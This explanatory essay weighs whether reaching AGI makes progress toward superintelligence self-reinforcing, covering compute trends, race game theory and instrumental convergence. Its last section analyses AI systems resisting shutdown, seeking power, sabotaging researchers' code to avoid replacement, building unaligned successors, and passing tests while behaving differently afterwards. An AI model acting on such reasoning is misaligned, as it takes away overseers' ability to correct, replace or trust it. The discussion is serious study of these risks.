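# Does reaching AGI make the path to superintelligence self-reinforcing, and what would slow it?

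## What does it mean for the path from AGI to superintelligence to reinforce itself?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is a system far beyond that. An old argument holds that the path from AGI to ASI will be short because designing AI systems is itself cognitive work. A system that does this work well helps build a better one, which helps more, and so on. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, whether AI speeds up human researchers or does all the research itself. If the feedback makes progress speed up sharply, the result is usually called an intelligence explosion.

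### Where the two thresholds lie

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This excludes systems that excel in only one field, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

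They show how high the bar is with a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of experts work together on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI reliably does better than these experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Fixing the date keeps the standard from rising as better tools let people do more. Otherwise, in the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

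Older definitions were looser. *The Singularity* (David Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the argument, defined superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody knows how to measure such a distance. The DeepMind test is also impractical, as its inventors admit, but it is clear what would pass it. It also allows a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a very large and very fast organisation of human-level systems might qualify.

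### Good's argument and the step it assumes

The classic statement of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it. Spelled out, they run like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
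2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

I. J. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. That forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on the date.

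The third line follows from the definition and the second premise, but the fourth has a gap. Even if a better designer can build something better than its own designer could, the new improvement may be smaller than the last one or take longer to arrive. Good's conclusion needs an extra premise, that each gain makes the next gain at least as easy to get.

Chalmers isolated this premise and called it the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without it, a series of machines can fit Good's first four lines and still not produce an explosion. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, on some agreed measure, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But suppose, as Chalmers does, that the gains shrink, so that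 a 10% step leads to a 5% step, then to one of 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still builds a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

Defenders reasonably reply that the thesis only has to hold for enough steps, within one suitable family of systems, to get from slightly to vastly superhuman. Critics answer that it may not hold even that far. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad points to the record of computer hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers plainly did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in performance.

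This difficulty is real, though perhaps smaller than it looks. Whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, for instance, a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. Chalmers concedes that the choice of scale is also a problem for the argument, since for any measure of intelligence on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. The hardware record also covers only what more transistors achieved while humans did the designing, so it is weak evidence of what happens when the thing that improves is also the designer.

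### Effective compute

AI has improved quickly without any such machine. Researchers usually express the pace as growth in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. One that does the same job with a third of the computation has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

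Genewein and colleagues build their estimate from three yearly growth factors. Hardware improvements give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Better algorithms contribute a factor of about 3. Since the three compound,

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to tenfold a year. The uncertainty is considerable. They also cite an estimate of sixfold for algorithms, which would double the total.

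Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Even if investment stopped growing, improvements in hardware and algorithms would together cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At fourfold, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

But effective compute is an input to AI, and capability may not grow at the same rate. If every further step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces one step a year, and progress doesn't accelerate. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Nobody has settled which is closer to the truth above the human level.

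### Workers that can be copied

Reaching the human level would make a difference to these trends mainly because a digital researcher differs from a human one in ways that have little to do with being cleverer. It takes decades to raise and educate a scientist. Once a company has a program that does a scientist's work, it can copy the program exactly, including everything the program has learned, and run as many copies as its chips allow.

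Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so hardware on the scale needed to create the first automated researcher could then run a great many copies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year and the efficiency of running them about tenfold, which together allow 25 times as many AI workers each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

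Suppose AI systems one day contribute as much research effort as all human researchers do. Call each contribution 1, for a total of 2. A year later the humans still contribute about 1 and the AI systems 25, so the total is 26. This assumes that the trends last until AI matches human effort and that the systems' owners spend the extra computing power on research, and either assumption could fail. Research effort could grow this much without any single system being smarter than a person.

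Copies can also think faster when they run on more or better chips. A company can pause a copy, restart it or move it to new hardware. Copies can read whole books in seconds, hold far more in working memory than people do, and directly share what they have learned. Identical copies can also combine the adjustments that each one gets from training.

Chalmers distinguishes Good's runaway from a second kind, which depends only on speed and which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level systems need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, but the systems then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Computers can't become infinitely fast, and real chips have to be made in factories, but the example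 shows that research could speed up enormously without the researchers becoming any more intelligent.

Human organisations benefit a good deal from differences among their members. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a million copies of one model would gain anything comparable from working together.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say the path from AGI to superintelligence will reinforce itself may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

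The most modest claim is that **progress continues after AGI**, which requires no feedback. If investment keeps growing and chips and algorithms keep improving as they have, people will be able to run more and better systems each year, whoever does the research. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, and the growth in effective compute is a good reason to think so.

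A stronger claim is that **progress feeds on itself but fades**. Better AI speeds up AI research, but each round of improvement adds less than the last, and the extra speed wears off. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the possibilities with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The outcome depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to, on average. While that number stayed below one, neutrons still produced more neutrons, but each small withdrawal of the control rod only made the neutron count climb and then level off at a higher value. Similarly, AlphaZero, an AI program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, built on its own improvements and then reached a plateau.

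The most dramatic claim about the path from AGI to superintelligence is that progress would accelerate. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor in Chicago, though he doesn't offer it as evidence about AI. When Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, the neutron multiplication factor rose to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until his team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. A factor barely above one was enough for the reaction to grow roughly 16,000-fold. The example understates the claim in one way, because the reaction grew at a constant rate, while in an intelligence explosion the rate itself would rise.

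Suppose, using invented figures, that effective compute now grows tenfold a year. If progress continues at its current pace, next year's factor is ten again, or somewhat less. If the feedback fades, the factor might rise to thirty for a year or two and then fall back. If progress accelerates, the factor rises to thirty, then a hundred, then a thousand, until some limit stops it. The second and third cases look the same in the early stages. Growth equations describe the conditions that separate them, but as with the threshold in Chicago, a small difference in the strength of the feedback can make a very large difference to the outcome.

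### Why AGI need not be the trigger

The self-reinforcing loop depends on the ability to improve AI, which a system can have while lacking many other abilities. The loop could therefore start before a machine surpasses humans at everything, where Good's argument begins, and before AGI, where much later discussion begins. Chalmers noted that the argument works for any capacity that helps to produce more of itself, and that programming ability might be one. A system that writes excellent research code but cannot manage a kitchen is not an AGI on the DeepMind definition, but it can still speed up the work on its successor.

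AI abilities are very uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because AI will reach human level at its weakest skills long after its strongest. They also argue that weak forms of the feedback loop are under way, such as AI-assisted chip design and automated searches for better algorithms. So it can begin well before AGI.

Self-reinforcement might also fail to begin at AGI. The median human cannot do frontier AI research, so a system that only just met the definition of AGI, with no strengths above the median, would add little to a leading laboratory however many copies the laboratory ran. Such a system is unlikely ever to exist, because AI systems' abilities are so uneven, but the example shows that the starting point depends on how good a system is at AI research rather than on whether it is "human-level" overall.

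In late 2026, AI is very capable at some tasks and still weak at others. AI agents have proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, which was a famous open problem, and AI has moved a 500,000-line software project into a new programming language in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard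 set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Specialists quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) rejected the AGI label, but whether it applies makes little difference to the feedback loop.

### What the answer turns on

A machine may be able to design a better one, but people, AI systems or both must put that ability to use, and it matters which of them does. Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

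The loop's strength, or how much each improvement adds to the next, also matters. Good left out this premise, and it needs a measurement, not a word like "unquestionably".

Finally, progress can slow because research problems get harder, chips or data run short, experiments can't be rushed, or governments and companies decide to slow down. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between the forces that speed progress up and those that slow it down. In the long run, the difference between their growth rates decides the outcome, but that difference is hard to measure at the beginning, when a forecast would be most useful.

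## Would people push a human-level system further?

Somebody would have to pay for the step from AGI to superintelligence, and the companies nearest to it are already trying to automate the research involved. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The accompanying plan for computing power would cost $1.4 trillion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

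In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI said that it had met its first goal, an intern, and was making strong progress towards the second. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper and help with safety, but it adds that these reasons don't make rapid recursive self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

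Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI. It also wrote that the world should have the option of slowing down. Both companies are building the feedback loop but have left open how fast it should run.

### Profit, people and medicine

A company with a human-level system could sell it without improving it further, but probably not at a good price for long. The computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year, on the estimate given earlier. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the work today's AI can do to become a commodity, which customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers. That would hurt any seller that has stopped improving its system. Some customers will also want the best system available at almost any price. In computer security, for example, a defender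 needs a model that can keep up with the attacker's.

Relying on human staff also becomes a bigger drawback as AI gets faster, even if their pay never changes. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of the work on a project and does it ten times as fast. The project now takes 19% of its original time, and the work left to people has grown from a tenth of the schedule to more than half. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't go more than ten times as fast as it originally did until that work is automated too. Anthropic has already had this problem. Human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes. By removing such delays one after another, managers could end up with a research process that needs no people, without ever having decided to build a superintelligence.

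People might also push further in the hope of curing diseases. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that faster AI progress was especially promising for science and medicine. If a more capable system would find a cure a year sooner, stopping would mean another year of deaths from the disease. This is a serious moral argument, but it supports AI in general more strongly than it supports superintelligence. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and Genewein and colleagues say it is far from certain that a superintelligence could cure ageing.

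### Rival companies and rival states

Competition also makes companies worry about what will happen to them if they stop first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies racing to AGI when faster deployment makes a disaster for everyone more likely. It identifies a "suicide region", in which companies invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Financial markets add to the pressure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, was racing OpenAI to a stock market listing. Nolan judged a joint pause unlikely while several laboratories were preparing to sell shares.

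Governments have military reasons as well. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. A month earlier, the head of China's Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited his announcement as evidence that the US would hand China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone.

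*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the military reasoning into a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number for how hostile the two are:

security = own capability − (rivalry × rival's capability)

In the paper's formula, two countries with a capability of 100 each and a rivalry of 1 both have a security of zero. If one doubles its capability while the other pauses, the first gains 100 in security and the second loses 100. If both double, their security is still zero and they have only added to the danger. The paper concludes that each will cut safety to the minimum. That conclusion is almost inevitable, because the formula has no term for a catastrophe that hurts both countries. The paper's defence is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while loss of control lies in the future.

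### The selection argument

Some companies and countries might refuse to push a human-level system further. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that such refusals may not change much. Under competition, groups that adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse it tend to lose influence or disappear. Genewein and colleagues, including Dafoe, use this argument to explain why rivalry might override a deliberate slowdown.

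Suppose that ninety of a hundred equal companies decline to go beyond human-level AI. The other ten go further, and their sales double every year while the ninety companies' sales stay flat. After four years the ten have 64% of all sales, even though none of the ninety has changed its mind. In practice, most of the ninety would change their minds long before that, because they could foresee losing market share. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

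In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, Dafoe answered the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". His best example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. By his account, the policy lasted about 200 years. In 1853 an American fleet of steamships arrived to demand trade, and within a few decades Japan had rebuilt itself as an industrial power.

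The argument is persuasive about the direction of history but is little use for predicting timing, and two centuries is a long delay. Dafoe also concedes that military competition has declined a lot. Selection only favours technology that strengthens its owners, which a superintelligence beyond anyone's control would not do. But selection would not prevent someone from building one, because it removes a mistake only after somebody has made it, and this mistake could harm everyone.

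The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, expects the balance of power between the United States and China to depend on how well each spreads AI through its economy "over many decades". If he is right, countries can gain an advantage over rivals by using human-level AI widely, and being first to superintelligence matters less.

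### A game with two companies

Whether rivals must race depends on what they stand to gain and lose. In an example with invented figures, two companies each have a human-level system and can either race on or stop. If both stop, each earns 60 from the systems it has. If only one races, it earns 100 and its rival earns 20. If both race, each earns 50. Racing also risks a disaster that would hurt both companies equally, whoever caused it, so both subtract the expected loss from their earnings if either races.

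The table gives the result for A when that expected loss is small and when it is large. B's results mirror A's.

| | Expected loss of 10 | Expected loss of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 60 | 60 |
| A races, B stops | 90 | 55 |
| A stops, B races | 10 | −25 |
| Both race | 40 | 5 |

With the small loss, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 90 instead of 60 if B stops, and 40 instead of 10 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 40, when each would have had 60 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise even when the other keeps its own.

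With the large loss, A does better to stop if B stops, since 60 is more than 55, but still does better to race if B races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both companies may stop or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other. If *p* is the probability that B stops, then A gets on average 60*p* − 25(1 − *p*) by stopping and 55*p* + 5(1 − *p*) by racing. Stopping is better only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%. If the expected loss rises to 80, the required probability falls to 43%.

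With an expected loss of 80, a company can also rationally join a race that it expects to leave it worse off. If both race, each ends up at −30, but a company that stops alone ends up at −60. Once one company races, the other faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it joins, so that risk doesn't affect its choice. This assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added more than 30 to the expected loss, A would stop even while B raced.

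Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a fuller version with two states, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If leaders think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, both states race, especially when they are nearly level. If they expect greater harm, they face a trust dilemma, in which each state needs assurance that the other will stop. If they expect the harm to be greater still, both stop without that assurance. The model also includes a case in which the state that is ahead stops for safety and the other tries to overtake it. The researchers concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, but they think it is growing because more people see the danger as serious.

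Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that the usual reason for racing already implies a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would let one state overpower all others, its rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. And a system able to defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control. This is a good argument against racing for military dominance, but it is much weaker against a company that expects ordinary profits and risks.

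### Which game are the laboratories playing?

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Taken at face value, this describes a trust dilemma, since in a prisoner's dilemma a company that saw its rivals stop would race ahead. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same thing, hoping its rivals would believe it. The statement is also an expectation, not a commitment. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of using safety to slow its competitors, which the company denies.

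Anthropic's conduct also doesn't show whether the company prefers to race. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan recounts that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. Stopping alone is the worst result in both columns of the table, so a company would avoid it in either game.

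Support for a binding treaty wouldn't show whether companies are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain if an outside power forced both to stop. But they would resume unless someone punished them for it, whereas companies in a trust dilemma would stay stopped as long as each could see that the other had. The best evidence would therefore be how a company behaves when it can see that its rivals have stopped and nobody could penalise it for carrying on. Without such a case, it would help to know whether companies use the gaps in a partial agreement. Anthropic asks only for verification, which fits a trust dilemma, but it also writes that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous".

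### The case for stopping at human level

Much of the benefit may not require going beyond AGI. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI stayed at its mid-2026 level, with companies of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. In the first weeks of one security project, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, and patching them became the bottleneck. Katzke and Futerman think several narrow systems, each superhuman in its own field, might bring economic benefits similar to AGI's.

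These are good reasons for society to stop, but a company decides based on what its next model will earn, and the benefits of cheap, widely available AI go mostly to its users. Stopping at AGI is also hard to define, because enough fast copies of a human-level system could together amount to superintelligence. A limit would therefore have to cover the number and speed of copies, both of which customers pay for, as well as how intelligent each system is.

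The public is more cautious than the industry. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on the issue, so confirmation from another poll is useful. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to the institute, cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in support. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

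People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI development should wait, but public opinion can change what companies earn, through boycotts, lawsuits or laws. In the first column of the table, anything that cut a lone racer's earnings from 100 to below 70 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

People have held technologies back before, but the precedents fit AI only partly. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The pause worked, but it lasted only until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, and far less money was at stake than with AI. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of nuclear missiles and inspected each other's sites. But missiles have no paying customers, and both countries kept plenty of other nuclear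 weapons. Anthropic cites the treaty as a hopeful example but says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Japan was able to give up guns for much longer because the sea protected it and no stronger power came to threaten it. For superintelligence, the closest equivalent to that protection is the enormous cost of computing power, which only a few companies and states can afford. If they all stopped, no outsider could overtake them at first, but this protection would weaken as computing became cheaper.

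## Would AI systems themselves seek greater capability?

The feedback loop works even if AI systems have no desires. Each time Anthropic releases a model, its staff give the model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model does this because it was asked to. AI can also produce better training data for the next generation of models, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and this requires no ambition either.

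If AI systems sought greater capability on their own, people deciding to stop might not be enough, while systems that preferred to hold back might slow the self-reinforcing loop even if people wanted it to continue. Writers have argued for both possibilities. When they say that an AI "wants" something, they need only mean that it reliably acts to bring it about.

### Why almost any goal might favour greater ability

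In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk to AI researchers, Omohundro (2009) made an early case that AI systems would seek greater capability. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A better algorithm would improve every future game, so improving itself serves its goal unusually well. For similar reasons, it would resist being switched off and try to acquire more resources. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a capable system would treat the ban as a problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second system to do the work.

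Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom's list of means includes survival, resources, better technology, keeping one's final goals unchanged and greater intelligence. The argument for the last of these is short:

1. Better reasoning leads to better decisions.
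2. Better decisions make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are.
3. So agents with many different goals have a reason to become more intelligent.
4. So many intelligent agents are likely to try.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case for AIs that become able to change themselves.

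The fourth step is the weakest, and Bostrom allows for exceptions. Gaining intelligence takes time and effort, and an agent that can rely on expert advice may not need much of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom expects agents to have the strongest motive to seek more intelligence if they have almost unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

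A simple calculation shows why the size of the goal matters. Suppose an AI has *T* days to work on something and can spend *d* of them on an upgrade that makes it *k* times as fast. The upgrade pays only if

*k*(*T* − *d*) > *T*, which means *T* > *kd*/(*k* − 1).

If an AI could double its speed by spending ten days on an upgrade, the upgrade would be worthwhile only if the AI had more than 20 days in total. With 100 days, it would get 180 days' worth of work done instead of 100, but with 15 days it would get only ten days' worth done instead of 15.

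An agent may not pursue something even if it would benefit greatly from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might recognise that more computing power would help with its task and still not take it without permission.

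### What the formal results prove

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to support the thesis with formal models. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents in Markov decision processes, which are simple models of a world as a set of states, with a reward for each state and rules for moving between them. In their main example, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. It can stay permanently in any of four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right.

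If we reassign any set of rewards to the states in every possible way, each of the four resting places is the best equally often, so shutdown is the best in only a quarter of the assignments. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal in at least three-quarters of them for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues had proved a bound of one-half, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised it to three-quarters. The fraction can be much higher in worlds with more places to go.

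The theorems are correct, but they count every assignment of rewards equally, while real developers choose rewards for a purpose. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems also assume optimal behaviour in a finite world, and trained systems rarely act optimally. The claim that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture. The theorems can show why an agent would stay switched on, but not why it would want to become more intelligent, because an agent that already acts optimally can't get any better at choosing.

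Thorstad adds a counterexample that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. Either designers can make most agents harmless by adding a Dreamland, or the number of states on a map is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The second is far more plausible, and it also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

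In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what a perfectly rational superintelligence would do if its desires were completely random. He finds that it would still be more likely to make some choices than others. Suppose the AI can either keep its present desires and later choose between A and B, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose A. The three possible outcomes are A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and A with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three. For a similar reason, it will tend to prefer choices that leave it more options later.

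But Gallow finds no general tendency to seek intelligence, technology or resources, and perhaps a slight tendency against seeking intelligence. An agent with random desires is more likely to love or hate a guaranteed outcome than a gamble over many outcomes, because the good and bad outcomes in a gamble tend to cancel out. When the agent has three or more options, a predictable option is therefore more likely to be its favorite than an unpredictable one. Becoming more intelligent is unpredictable because the agent can't foresee what its smarter self will choose.

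Gallow's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that rationality alone produces a drive for self-improvement, but it is weaker as a forecast. It assumes that an AI's desires are picked at random, so the AI is as likely to hate the act of upgrading itself as to want what the upgrade would bring. Companies instead train AI to complete tasks, and greater ability helps with most long tasks. Whether a motive to improve emerges therefore depends on which goals training produces, which the theorems and Gallow's proofs don't establish.

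### Why an AI might hold back

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that the usual reason people have to fear a more capable AI, that its goals may conflict with theirs, also applies to an AI about to build its own successor. If the AI can't make the successor share its goals, the successor may compete with it for resources or destroy it. A rational AI should therefore wait to build one until it has solved the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals one intends.

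An AI can't easily copy the goal it actually learned into a successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Training the successor on the same reward might not work either, because Salib argues that a system often learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. When researchers moved the agent to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same reward might come to value casting it.

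Salib expects AI to learn to recognise this danger first, improve AI next and solve alignment last, because he thinks each is harder than the one before. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment proves easier than improving AI, a system could safely upgrade itself as soon as it was able to, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

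An AI's fear of a successor doesn't always outweigh the possible gain from building one. Suppose a successor would achieve *k* times as much as the present AI if it shared the AI's goal, and nothing if it didn't. If *q* is the probability that it shares the goal, building it is worthwhile on average when *qk* is greater than 1. For a successor ten times as effective, anything above a 10% chance is enough. An AI that can raise *q* by waiting has a good reason to wait if it has time, but one that expects its owners to replace it next month has much less to lose by building a successor now. Salib mentions replacement as a reason for AIs to sabotage human research, for example by adding bugs to researchers' code, but it is also a reason for them to gamble on a successor of their own.

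Salib's argument also covers only systems that act on goals of their own. He excludes tools that people use to improve AI, and these are enough to keep the loop going. The conditions for the pause he predicts are roughly met: GPT-4 could already explain the danger in 2024, AI has since become good at much of AI research, and alignment remains unsolved. But Claude models help build later Claude models when Anthropic's staff ask them to. This doesn't refute Salib, since the staff choose the goals, but it suggests that AI's own caution is not currently slowing the loop.

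### Trusting a smarter successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a mathematical version of Salib's problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goals. Before it builds a successor, it has to approve what the successor will do. It can't check every future decision, because an agent able to do that would have little need for a smarter successor. So it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, which means proving that whatever the successor proves is true.

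If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the agent must in effect prove that its own proofs are reliable. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this impossible for any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove

"if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true",

then it can already prove *P*. A system that could vouch for all its own proofs could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a weaker one again, so the line can't continue indefinitely in this way.

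Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle, and it applies only to agents that insist on proof. People promote colleagues and elect governments without proof, and an AI could likewise rely on tests and probabilities. But a successor might behave well in every test and differently afterwards, which is also a problem for people testing AI. The more capable the successor is, the harder this is for a weaker system to notice. An AI should therefore hesitate if it needs to be nearly certain, but it need not if it accepts moderate risks.

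### When the reason to hold back disappears

An AI that has solved alignment has no reason to hesitate over whether its successor would share its goals. If greater capability serves those goals, it should improve itself as fast as it can. Whether this is good for people depends on whose goals they are. An AI with a simple goal that it can write down exactly might solve alignment sooner than one with complicated values like those of humans.

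Whether an AI cares about its own survival matters less than it seems. Bostrom argues that for software, which can move between machines and copy itself, keeping its goals matters more than keeping any particular body or program. An AI that cares about paper clips but not about itself would let a better paper-clip maker replace it, but would refuse to build a successor that prefers staples. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. If they are right, an AI could let its goals change without being irrational, and Salib's brake would be weaker. But an agent that cares today about what happens next year still has a reason to care about its successor's goals.

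Competition could push AIs to improve themselves even if all of them are cautious. An AI that expects its rivals to improve themselves may do the same to avoid falling behind, as companies do in the trust dilemma described earlier. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people because there may be few of them and they could show one another their code. He concedes that this works only if they can understand the code. Otherwise, they would have trouble trusting each other for the same reason that they can't trust a successor. AIs that could read one another's goals from code would probably be close to solving alignment.

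Small steps are a more serious problem for Salib's argument. An AI might accept a change that carries only a 1% risk of altering its goals. After 100 such changes, the chance that its goals have survived intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The AI might not reverse the changes either because, as Salib notes, a system whose goals had drifted would want to preserve the new ones. He takes this as another reason for caution, but an AI that judges each change separately could still make many of them.

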